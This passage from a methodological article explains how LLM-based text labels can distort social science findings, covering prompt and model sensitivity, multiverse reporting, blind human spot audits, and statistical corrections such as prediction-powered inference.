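Changing the prompt moved the hate speech figure by up to 10 points, and changing the model moved it by up to 32. No prompt helped in every case. Asking the models to reason before answering brought Mistral closer to the human labels on both tasks, but it moved Qwen further away on abortion.

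Kotte describes Zephyr as too lenient and Mistral and Qwen as too strict, and suggests that training models to give socially acceptable answers can cause either error. The models also differ in their underlying networks and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Zephyr also wasn't lenient in every respect. On hate speech, it missed 32% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and these errors cancelled out, so its total matched the true one. Its leniency is clearest on offensive language, where it missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest. Mistral and Qwen missed 31% and 26% of the offensive tweets, and wrongly flagged 17% and 18% of the rest.

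If 30% of a collection were offensive, then at these rates Zephyr would label 10% of it offensive, Mistral 32% and Qwen 35%. A team that labeled last year's tweets with Zephyr and this year's with Qwen would report that offensive language had more than tripled, even if the true share had stayed at 30%.

A benchmark average would not have revealed this problem. Qwen had the best average macro-F1 across Kotte's six tasks, but its hate speech total was 28 points too high. These models have only 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the error sizes may not carry over to newer models.

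### Thousands of comparisons

Kotte's audit covers shares within one collection, whereas Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied differences between groups. They had 18 models label texts for 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis on the same texts, once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

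Taking the human labels as correct, the model's labels can lead to four wrong conclusions:

| Wrong conclusion | Human labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positive finding | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Missed effect | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Wrong sign | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |
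| Wrong size | Significant difference | Significant, same direction, but larger or smaller |

A false positive finding is a mistaken conclusion about two groups, whereas a detector's false positive rate concerns single texts. Baumann and colleagues call the problem "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. They also use the term for honest mistakes.

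| Labels from | False positive findings | Missed effects | Wrong signs | Overall risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Random labeling | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | – |

The overall risk is the simple average of the false positive rate in comparisons with no difference in the human labels and the rate of missed effects and wrong signs in comparisons with a difference. It is not the share of published findings that are wrong, because that share also depends on how many of the tested differences are real.

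Misses outnumber false positive findings, as one would expect if labeling errors usually shrink differences. Random labels, which have the same error rates in both groups, rarely produced a significant difference where the human labels had none. GPT-4o's labels did so in 26% of such cases, which suggests that its errors often differed between the groups. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 68% of the time, which is only about 2.6 times as often. A test with the conventional 5% false positive rate and 80% power would give a ratio of 16.

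The risk of a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4o, it was 2% when judging humor in Reddit jokes and 52% when identifying where eleven-year-olds, in essays from 1969, imagined living at 25. For some models, it exceeded 65% on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Higher accuracy reduced the risk on average, but some configurations with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time when identifying whether an essay mentioned being a housewife. Agreement among the human labelers did not predict the risk.

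The risk of error was highest near the threshold of statistical significance. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. Errors were also most common when the p-value from the model's own labels was close to 0.05, though they still occurred further away. A researcher without human labels can therefore use the model's p-value to help judge the risk.

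GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now old, and current models could have lower rates. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 points, but that is weak evidence about models that are better in other ways. Researchers would have to measure current models to find out.

### How good is the standard of truth?

The study assumes that the human labels contain no errors and that a non-significant result means there is no difference. Both assumptions are debatable. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts this as a false positive, although the two estimates may be nearly identical. Such cases must account for some of the 70% near the threshold.

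Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates from human and model labels differed significantly. For GPT-4o, they did in 61% of the wrong conclusions but in only 45% of the false positive findings. In the other 55%, the test could not rule out that human and model labels gave the same difference. The researchers also replaced the yes-or-no judgment based on the human labels with an estimated probability that each effect was real. GPT-4o's rate of false positive findings then rose by about 12 points, its rates of missed effects and wrong signs fell, and the overall risk changed little.

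Neither check deals with errors in the human labels. The team dropped texts on which labelers disagreed, which removes many mistakes but also the ambiguous texts that a real corpus contains. Many tasks had only one labeler per text, so there were no disagreements to filter on.

Just under half of the hypotheses compared texts using information that came with the data, such as an author's party or gender. Software generated the rest by splitting texts by length, by keyword or at random. It picked some keywords because they produced the largest differences in the labels. If those were the human labels, as seems likely, chance will have inflated some of the differences, and a model that measured the true difference could appear to miss an effect.

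The figure of roughly one in three is therefore good evidence of how often a study using these models would have contradicted the same study using human labels. It is weaker evidence of how often the models were actually wrong.

### The average prompt and the most convenient one

For each comparison, Baumann and colleagues also checked whether at least one configuration would give a particular wrong answer. If so, someone could reach that answer by trying many configurations and reporting the one they like.

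| Wrong answer available | Any of the 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best models, and two prompts must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where there is none | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| No significant difference where there is one | 98% | 68% | 61% |
| Significant difference in the wrong direction | 68% | 20% | 13% |

Restricting the search to good models makes reversals much rarer, but false positive findings and misses remain easy to arrange.

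This seems to conflict with another result from the study, that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk. That figure comes from a regression that predicts whether a conclusion is wrong, and all its predictors together explained 15% of the variance. The regression described prompts only by whether they included examples and whether they were detailed or brief. It also controlled for F1, which depends on the prompt (the best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average). So the figure means that adding examples or detail does little to lower the average risk once F1 is taken into account, but it doesn't measure how much the results differ between two paraphrases of a prompt.

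Prompts with the same error rate can fail on different hypotheses. Suppose five paraphrases each give a wrong answer on 20% of hypotheses, and no two fail on the same one. The choice of paraphrase then explains none of the variance in risk, which is always 20%. But someone who runs all five and keeps the answer they want can get a wrong answer on every hypothesis. The real prompts overlapped in their errors, so choosing among them would give wrong answers on fewer hypotheses than in this example. The rates in the table also allow a choice of model, so paraphrasing alone would produce lower rates.

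### Why more text makes the interval worse

An ordinary confidence interval describes the uncertainty from having sampled some texts and not others. It takes the configuration as given. Messing adds the missing sources of variation. Leaving out the terms for interactions and repeated runs, the formula is:

variance of the estimate = variance between texts ÷ number of texts + variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts + variance between models ÷ number of models

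Adding more texts shrinks only the first term. If a study uses one model and one prompt, the other two terms do not shrink, however large the corpus is.

Suppose half of all texts express a value, and the measured share varies between configurations of model and prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 texts, the 95% interval from one configuration is about ±10 points, and it contains the average over all configurations about 91% of the time. With 1,000 texts, the interval is about ±3 points and contains that average 64% of the time. With 10,000 texts, it is about ±1 point and contains it 25% of the time.

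Messing found the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Three models judged 4,676 such pairs, each model using five prompts. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but their coverage fell to 78% with 2,000 pairs. Intervals that included the variation between judges and prompts stayed at or above 95%. Coverage here is how often an interval contained the average of all 15 combinations. Good coverage therefore means that an interval allows for the choice of judge and prompt, but the average itself may still be wrong.

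The sources of variance depend on the task. On a safety benchmark called AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from the combination of the two, because the same wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient. Wording can therefore change a particular judge's results even when it has almost no effect on average.

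These figures are for averages and shares. A difference between groups is somewhat less sensitive to the choice of prompt, because a prompt that raises the measured share equally in both groups leaves the difference unchanged. To calculate a realistic interval for a difference, a researcher has to measure how much the difference itself varies between configurations.

### Reporting the whole spread

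Researchers can show how much a finding depends on the model and prompt by running many configurations and reporting all the results, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. Baumann and colleagues recommend this, along with registering the models, prompts and settings in advance so that nobody can leave out unwelcome results. The prompts should differ only in wording. Messing requires them to share the same coding rule, answer format and scoring, since a prompt that changes the definition of a value measures something else.

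*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends checking separately how results vary across models, prompts and repeated runs of one configuration, to find where any instability comes from. Researchers can then use a small pilot to decide where to spend the budget. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges would halve the standard error at nine times the cost of a single configuration. A full design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as a single configuration and reduce the error by only another 5%.

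Suppose a researcher uses five models, with three prompts each, to compare appeals to tradition in texts from two groups. A useful report would include the range of differences (−1 to +6 points), the median (3), and the fact that all three negative results came from one model. Readers could then look at the texts that this model labeled differently from the others. They wouldn't know to do this if the report gave only the median, or only the statement that "results were robust in 12 of 15 configurations".

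Registering a plan does little good if the researcher has already tried the configurations in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests committing to a configuration and then running it on a model that hasn't been released yet. In the paper's own preregistered test, seven configurations gave a false result on an existing model, and six of them did not on the first eligible model released afterward. Seven cases are few, but the method makes sense because nobody can tune a prompt to a model they can't use. It doesn't protect against errors that old and new models share.

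### What a flip and a consistent result are worth

It is tempting to dismiss a finding that disappears under another prompt, and to trust one that survives them all. Baumann and colleagues' rates for the seven best models make it possible to work out how much evidence each outcome provides, again taking the human labels as the truth:

| Across all configurations of the seven best models | When there is no difference | When there is a difference | Likelihood ratio |
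|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in every one | 5% | 32% | About 7 |
| Significant in some | 65% | 58%–68% | About 1 |
| Significant in none | 30% | At most 10% | At most 1/3 |

The fact that a finding flips when the model or prompt changes is hardly evidence for or against it, because real differences flip about as often as nonexistent ones. Among dozens of configurations, at least one will often shrink a real difference below statistical significance. The share of configurations that find the difference, and how good those configurations are, should be better evidence than the existence of an exception.

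A finding that is significant in every configuration deserves more confidence, but a likelihood ratio of 7 is modest. It would raise the odds of the surprising finding about tradition and age from 1:5 to only 7:5. In about 5% of the comparisons where the human labels showed no difference, every configuration of the best models found one. Some of these differences may be real but hidden by noise in the human labels, and others may come from errors that all the models share.

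According to the human labels, two-thirds of Kotte's abortion tweets opposed abortion. All 12 configurations underestimated that share, and 11 estimated it at below half, so a researcher who reported the whole spread would still have concluded that opponents were probably a minority. Changing models would not have fixed the dialect error in Törnberg's test either, since all 19 models shared it.

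## Human spot audits

To find an error that all the models share, a person has to read the texts. In a *human spot audit*, people label a sample of the texts that a detector has already labeled, and an analyst compares the two sets of labels. How much the comparison can show depends on which texts people label and what they know when they label them.

### How to audit a finding

An audit applies only to the detector that produced the finding, so the analyst should first settle on the model, the prompt and the coding rule. The audit itself takes five steps:

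1. Divide each group of texts into those the detector flagged and those it didn't. A comparison of two groups gives four piles.
2. Draw a random sample from every pile. If the same text recurs many times, label it once and note how many copies it stands for.
3. Shuffle the samples together and hide the detector's labels. Hide the group too where possible, by removing names, dates and sources.
4. Have at least two people label every text on their own before they discuss any of them.
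5. Work out the share of errors in each pile, with a confidence interval, and weight each pile by its size.

The second reader tests the coding rule. If two careful people often disagree when they apply it, the detector is not the only problem. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend using two readers who did not help make the reference labels and who get the same instructions as the model. The more often these readers also disagree with the reference labels, the more of the model's error Xu and colleagues attribute to task ambiguity.

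### What flagged and unflagged texts reveal

Suppose a value appears in 2% of 10,000 texts, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%.

| | Express the value | Don't express it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 4.74% of the texts, but only 38% of its flags are right, because texts without the value outnumber texts with it by 49 to 1.

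A reader who labels 100 flagged texts will agree with about 38 of the flags. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 29% to 48%, which is narrow enough to establish that most flags are wrong. But labeling only flagged texts doesn't show how many real cases the detector missed, so the 180 correct flags could be nearly all the real cases or a small fraction of them.

Misses occur only among unflagged texts, and a reader usually has to label many of these to find one. In this example, a reader who labels 100 unflagged texts has an 81% chance of finding no misses. If a share *m* of the unflagged texts were misses, the chance of finding none in *n* texts would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* × *n* is about 3. So if a reader labels *n* texts and finds no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*).

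If an audit of 100 unflagged texts finds no misses, the limit is 3%, or about 286 missed cases among the 9,526 unflagged texts. At that limit, the detector would have found only 180 of 466 cases, a true positive rate of about 39%, and the value would appear in 4.7% of texts instead of 2%. The same audit result is also compatible with a detector that catches every case.

To show that this detector finds at least 80% of cases, an analyst would need to check about 2,000 unflagged texts. That sample would typically contain four misses, which puts the upper limit for the miss rate at 0.46%, or 44 missed cases compared with the 180 found. If the detector gives each text a probability, the analyst can check fewer texts by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where most misses should be, and lightly from the rest.

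The analyst also has to weight the samples. Someone who pools 100 flagged and 100 unflagged texts without weighting them will probably count 38 real cases, all flagged, and 62 false alarms among the other 162 texts. These counts give a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 38%, when the real figures are 90% and 3%. The estimates are wrong because flagged texts made up half of the sample but less than 5% of the corpus.

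### Why each group needs its own sample

Error rates can differ greatly between groups of texts without the overall precision showing it. Suppose two groups contain 10,000 texts each, the value appears in 2% of each group, and the detector finds 90% of the cases in both. Its false positive rate is 1% in group A and 5% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 278 (2.8%) | 670 (6.7%) | 948 (4.7%) |
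| Correct flags | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Precision | 65% | 27% | 38% |

The value looks more than twice as common in group B, and false positives account for the whole difference. An audit that pools flagged texts from both groups would find a precision of 38%, which hides the difference in precision between the groups. Multiplying both groups' shares by 38% would still leave a false difference of 1.5 points. Auditing 100 flagged texts from each group would clearly show the difference in precision, with intervals of about 55% to 74% for A and 19% to 36% for B.

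Precision rises with prevalence, so unequal precision alone doesn't indicate an artifact. In Yeste and Rosso's example of manifestos and news, the error rates were equal, but 62% of the flags were right in manifestos and 39% in news. A better comparison is the share of all texts that the detector flagged correctly, which is the flagged share times the precision. In their example, this share is 7% for manifestos and 3% for news, so a difference remains. In the example above, it is 1.8% in both groups, with a margin of error on the difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

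If correct flags put one group ahead by 1 percentage point, missed cases in the other group could still cancel the lead. To rule that out with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to check about 300 unflagged texts from the trailing group and find no misses, which puts the upper bound on the share of missed cases among them at about 3/300, or 1%.

### Two audits that found errors

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that makes AI models refuse harmful spoken requests. A small language model judged whether each response was unsafe. To check its judgments, annotators read 500 responses from five models, with and without the defense. They did not know which model had produced a response, whether the defense was on, or what the judge had decided.

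The annotators considered 186 responses unsafe, and the judge flagged 226. It made 43 false alarms and 3 misses, so its precision was 81% (interval 75% to 86%), and about 1% of the responses it passed were unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which most researchers would regard as good. But the errors were far from random. The judge seems to have reacted to the topic, since in all 43 false alarms the model had clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous or suggesting a legal alternative.

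Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge overstates how often attacks succeed, which is right for this sample. They also conclude that it understates how much the defense helps, but that doesn't follow. Their error table combines all models and both conditions, so it doesn't show whether false alarms were more common with or without the defense. If the defense shortens refusals, it also removes the discussions that set off false alarms, and the measured success rate would fall even if the models were no safer.

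How much this matters depends on the size of the improvement. For the model Qwen2-Audio, the measured success rate fell from 51.6% to 10.8% on one set of requests, and false alarms could hardly explain most of that drop. For Voxtral-Mini, the rate fell only from 34% to 30%, and a modest shift in false alarms could explain the whole drop. Counting the 43 false alarms separately for each condition would require no new reading.

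The other audit comes from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), which searched 777,453 English conversations for users mistreating chatbots, using lists of word patterns for eight kinds of mistreatment. Profanity was flagged most often, in 0.79% of user messages. One author read 55 of the messages flagged for profanity and found only 9 in which the user was swearing at the assistant, a precision of 16% (interval 9% to 28%). The coding rule excluded bad language in quotations, fiction or role-play.

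Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples from all eight categories. By its labels, precision was 38% overall but ranged from 1% for identity hate to 82% for jailbreak attempts (instructions meant to switch off a model's safety rules). After they adjusted for precision, jailbreak attempts replaced profanity as the most common kind of mistreatment.

The same author also read 29 messages that neither the word patterns nor OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and found mistreatment in 4 of them (14%, interval 5.5% to 31%). The two detectors together had flagged about 5% of messages. If 14% of the unflagged messages contained mistreatment, the detectors caught at most 27% of all mistreatment, even if every flag was right. If only 5.5% did, they caught at most 49%. All 29 messages came from one part of the data, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows, but the sample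 still casts doubt on any low estimate of mistreatment in the broad sense.

Some shortcuts weakened the audit. The stored messages were cut off at 600 characters, so in 13% of cases the language model didn't receive the words that had triggered the flag. The author also read the first rows of each list instead of a random sample. Among the messages that only the moderation tool had flagged, 5 of the first 22 (23%) were aimed at the assistant, compared with 8% of the whole list.

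The samples also combined messages to all the chatbots, although one of the main findings compares them. The moderation tool flagged user abuse in 0.5% to 7.2% of conversations, depending on the model, a thirteenfold difference. But the language model labeled only about 13% of the flagged messages as hostile to the assistant, and many of the others asked the assistant to write something toxic. The difference between models may therefore mostly reflect how many users wanted toxic text from each one. Checking separate samples from the models with the lowest and highest rates would help to test this.

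### Blind labels and displayed labels

Annotators work faster when they can see the detector's labels and only have to approve or correct them. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared checking with and without visible labels on Polish texts that a language model had labeled for 24 emotions and other qualities. Two annotators first checked 40 texts with the model's labels visible, and they agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to visible labels for another 160 texts.

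They give no figure for the decrease, and two annotators could hardly have measured a small one precisely. But even a small bias from displaying labels can outweigh the benefit of the time saved. In the example with 38% precision, readers could label 150 flagged texts with labels displayed in the time it takes to label 100 blind, which would narrow the margin of error from 9.5 points to 7.8. If seeing the label led them to accept one in ten of the wrong flags, measured precision would rise by 6 points, and labeling more texts would not remove that bias.

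Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied how language models weigh four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A classifier tagged each sentence of the models' advice with the principles it discussed. The researchers checked the classifier once with its labels displayed and once with blind labels. In the displayed check, two reviewers saw the classifier's output for 1,119 tagged and untagged sentences and accepted it for 85.6% and 85.5% of them, respectively.

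The reviewers did not look for missing tags, so the check roughly measures precision but does not measure misses. The figure slightly overstates precision because it includes 184 sentences with no tags, where the reviewers had nothing to reject. If they accepted all of those, they accepted about 83% of the sentences that had tags.

Errors at this rate could affect one of the study's main results, that models usually discuss the principles on both sides of a dilemma. A principle counts as discussed if even one sentence is tagged with it. The sampled responses averaged 11 sentences, and about 14.5% of sentences had an unjustified tag. If those tags fell at random and evenly across the four principles, a response that never touched on a given principle would still have about a one-in-three chance of being counted as discussing it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that unjustified tags could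 inflate the result, and that they did not test whether the errors affected both sides of a dilemma equally.

The blind check covered a different set of tags, which describe the 50 medical cases the models had to decide. Each case has two possible treatments and eight tags, which record whether each treatment promotes, violates or is neutral toward each principle. When physicians reviewed the cases with the tags visible, they left the tags unchanged in 32 of the 50. Eight physicians later tagged the same cases blind, and their tags matched the existing ones only 70% of the time, although all eight had helped build or approve the originals.

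These figures are hard to reconcile unless the display influenced the reviewers. If mismatches were independent, a blind physician would match all eight tags in only about 6% of cases. Mismatches surely cluster in difficult cases, but for all eight tags to match in 64% of cases, the blind physicians would have had to disagree with 83% of the tags in the remaining cases. Part of the explanation may be that approving a tag is a different task from choosing one. A reviewer who would pick "promotes" on a blank form can still accept "neutral" as defensible.

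When Chandak and colleagues repeated their analysis with the blind tags, the top-ranked principle changed for 6 of the 12 language models, but each model's distance from the physicians' priorities changed much less.

Blind checks can take little work when the task is simple. Another program in the study read each response and recorded which treatment the model had recommended. A reviewer who couldn't see the program's answers checked 50 responses and reached the same answer on all 50. By the rule of three, the program could still be wrong up to 6% of the time. That limit is much more useful for a common yes-or-no outcome than for a value that appears in 2% of texts.

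### What blinding can and cannot fix

Readers often belong to the analyst's own team and may expect the same results, so their labels might only confirm what the team already believed. Blinding readers to the detector's label and to each text's group partly addresses this, because they can't then defer to the label or favor a group.

Readers can often tell which group a text comes from even when the group is hidden. A party manifesto is easy to recognize, and slang can reveal an author's age. An analyst can check for this by asking readers to guess the group after they label each text. If they guess right 90% of the time, hiding the group achieved little.

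Hiding the group can also remove information that readers need. In Sap and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated tweets in African American English as less offensive when they were told the dialect. Using readers who speak the dialect is better than adding a note about it, because they can recognize harmless uses without being told anything about the comparison.

Blinding doesn't correct a misunderstanding that all the readers share. If everyone on a team reads ironic uses of "traditional" as sincere, and the detector scores them that way too, two blinded readers will confirm the detector's mistake. Blinding also doesn't remove expectations that the team has written into the coding rule. Recruiting readers from outside the team, especially from the communities that wrote the texts, makes a shared misunderstanding less likely but can't rule it out.

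The earlier example about age and appeals to tradition assumed that human relabeling had a 5% chance of confirming the difference if it was an artifact. If readers could guess the authors' ages and wanted the finding to be true, that chance might be 45%. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 18 to 2, and the odds of a real difference would rise only from 1:5 to 2:5.

For a surprising finding, however, readers normally expect the opposite. Most people would expect more appeals to tradition from seventy-year-olds than from twenty-year-olds, so readers who don't know what the detector found are unlikely to confirm the reverse out of prejudice. Shared expectations are a bigger problem for findings that everyone expected, which researchers are probably also less inclined to audit.

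### How often published studies check their labels

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. These researchers reported some kind of validation for 42 tasks and none for the other 8, which came from 6 papers. Five of those 8 tasks supplied data for a paper's main analysis. Some researchers may have made checks that they didn't report.

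Most tasks had some validation, but its quality varied. For 30 tasks, researchers compared the model's output with human labels or survey answers. For 6 tasks, they did not report how well the human labelers agreed. Some relied on percent agreement, which, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for chance.

For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another computational method, instead of or in addition to human labels. In 8 of these, the standard was an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, the word counter from the pager study, and in 6 of the 8 they had not tested the tool on their own material. On the pager messages, a detector would have scored higher against LIWC by labeling reboot notices as anger.

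Some human samples were also very small. One set of reference labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts, which is too few for a rare category. If 2% of posts express a value, a random sample of 50 contains one example on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. A larger corpus doesn't by itself require a larger sample, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many posts people read.

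## Correcting estimates with human labels

An audit can show that a detector's errors differ between two groups without showing how large the true difference between the groups is. The audit's human labels can help estimate that difference if the readers labeled a random sample from each group. Three main methods combine a few hundred human labels with thousands of detector labels, and they rest on different assumptions.

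### The adjusted count

The share of texts that a detector flags depends on the prevalence and on the detector's two error rates. An analyst who knows the error rates can therefore solve for the prevalence:

prevalence = (measured share − fpr) ÷ (tpr − fpr)

In the earlier example, the detector had a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flagged 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. The formula recovers the true shares, which are 6.3% ÷ 0.45 = 14% for manifestos and 2.7% ÷ 0.45 = 6% for news. Epidemiologists have corrected screening test results this way since the 1970s, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when language models grade other models' answers.

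The method is cheap because an analyst can measure the error rates once and apply them to every group. But that only works if the rates are the same in every group. Suppose the false positive rate is actually 8% in manifestos and 3% in news, and the analyst uses a pooled rate of 5% for both:

| | Manifestos | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Measured share | 13.9% | 5.8% | 8.1 points |
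| Corrected with the pooled rate | 19.7% | 1.8% | 17.9 points |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 14% | 6% | 8 points |

The raw difference is about right by luck, because the extra false positives in manifestos offset the usual shrinkage. The pooled correction adjusts for that shrinkage anyway by dividing the difference by 0.45, which more than doubles it.

The same thing happened in Yeste and Rosso's data. Three versions of the adjusted count got the corpus totals about right but inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. One version turned the 10.2-point difference in concern for all people into 30.4 points. Their average error per value was 3.7 to 8.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for simply counting flags at the matching thresholds.

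Using the same error rates to correct two models' scores can also widen a gap that already points the wrong way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often, but the judge's raw grades placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (true positive rate minus false positive rate was 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09).

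Finding no significant difference between the error rates for two models isn't enough to justify using the same rates to correct both. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference between the two models in tpr − fpr, but the shared correction still turned a true difference of +0.3 points into an estimated −8.9.

Measuring the error rates separately in each group removes this bias but adds a lot of noise. With a detector like the one above, a one-point error in the estimated false positive rate moves the corrected share by about two points. When Yeste and Rosso used separate rates, the genre differences were the right size on average, but the estimates were so noisy that none of the nine significant differences was still detectable. In Fiedler's biology example, separate rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. The noise grows as tpr and fpr get closer, and the formula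 is undefined when they are equal, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out by assumption. A detector with equal rates flags the same share of texts however common the value is, so its counts contain no information about prevalence.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* does not need the error rates. An analyst measures the detector's average error on the human-labeled texts and adds the correction to its overall share. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

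corrected share = detector's share in all texts + (human share − detector's share) in the labeled texts

An earlier example had two groups of 10,000 texts in which the value was equally common, but the detector flagged 10.1% of the first group and 5.35% of the second. Now people label 400 random texts from each group:

| | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, all texts | 10.1% | 5.35% | 4.75 points |
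| Detector, labeled texts | 41 of 400 (10.25%) | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | |
| People, labeled texts | 20 of 400 (5%) | 21 of 400 (5.25%) | |
| Correction | −5.25 points | −0.25 points | |
| Corrected share | 4.85% | 5.1% | −0.25 points |

To get the margin of error, the analyst scores each labeled text +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 if the detector matches the human label. The variance of these scores in each group, divided by 400, accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. If the detector found about half of the real cases, the 95% margin is about 3.8 points, so the corrected difference lies between about −4 and +3.6 points. This range excludes the original gap of 4.75 points, but a real difference of 3 points in either direction is still possible.

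The method works with any detector, however poor, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions. The labeled texts must come from the same population as the rest, which random sampling within each group ensures. The detector must be able to process every text. And the labeled texts must not have been part of the detector's training data, because a detector makes fewer errors on texts it was trained on, so the correction would be too small and the interval too narrow. A milder form of this risk arises when an analyst uses the same labels to choose the best of many prompts and to compute the correction. Setting some labels aside for choosing the prompt avoids this.

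### When the detector adds nothing

In the example, the analyst could also have used the human labels alone. They give 5% and 5.25%, the same difference of −0.25 points, but with a smaller margin of 3.1 points, so adding 20,000 detector labels made the estimate less precise.

According to Song and colleagues, when people label a small part of the corpus, the detector's errors must vary less than the human labels for the correction to improve on those labels alone. For a rare value, this means more than half of the detector's flags must be right. Only about a quarter were right in the first group and half in the second.

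A weighted version avoids the loss by adding to the human share only a fraction of the difference between the detector's share in all texts and its share in the labeled texts. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), any fixed fraction leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the example, the best fractions are about 0.2 and 0.5, and they reduce the margin from 3.1 to about 2.8 points. With such a weak detector, the gain is small. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about eight times as many human labels.

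### Sampling some texts more heavily

Random sampling wastes effort when a value is rare, because most of the texts that people read don't express it. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social science, lets researchers sample some texts more heavily than others. Each text that people read gets a corrected label:

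corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ chance of being sampled

The other texts keep their predicted labels. The analyst then averages the corrected labels in each group or uses them in a regression.

In the first group above, the detector flagged 1,010 of 10,000 texts. People might read one in five of the flagged texts and one in fifty of the others, about 380 in total. They would typically find 152 false alarms and 5 misses. Each false alarm represents 5 texts and each miss represents 50, so the corrected count is 1,010 − 152 × 5 + 5 × 50 = 500 texts, or 5%. Because each miss has such a large weight, finding a sixth would raise the estimate by half a percentage point.

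This calculation uses the detector's label as the prediction. Egami and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the human label from the detector's label and other information about the text. They split the labeled texts into parts so that no text's own human label affects its prediction. If every text has the same chance of being sampled and the prediction is the detector's label, their method is the same as unweighted prediction-powered inference.

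The main assumption is that researchers know each text's chance of being sampled and that this chance is never zero. If nobody reads any unflagged texts, no formula can correct for the texts the detector missed. Researchers who pick "interesting" texts by hand can't use the method either, because they don't know each text's chance of being chosen.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing social science datasets of about 500 texts each, using an older language model as the detector and 100 human labels. The table gives the typical error in the estimated share of each category, in percentage points:

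| Task | Detector's accuracy | Detector alone | Human labels alone | Both, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Adding the detector improved the misinformation estimate about as much as 35 extra human labels would have, but it barely helped with toxicity. The detector alone came closest to the true share on emotion, but nobody could have known this without human labels, and its 95% intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time on all three tasks. These tests estimated single shares. Differences between groups are harder to estimate because each group's share has its own uncertainty.

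### How many labels each group needs

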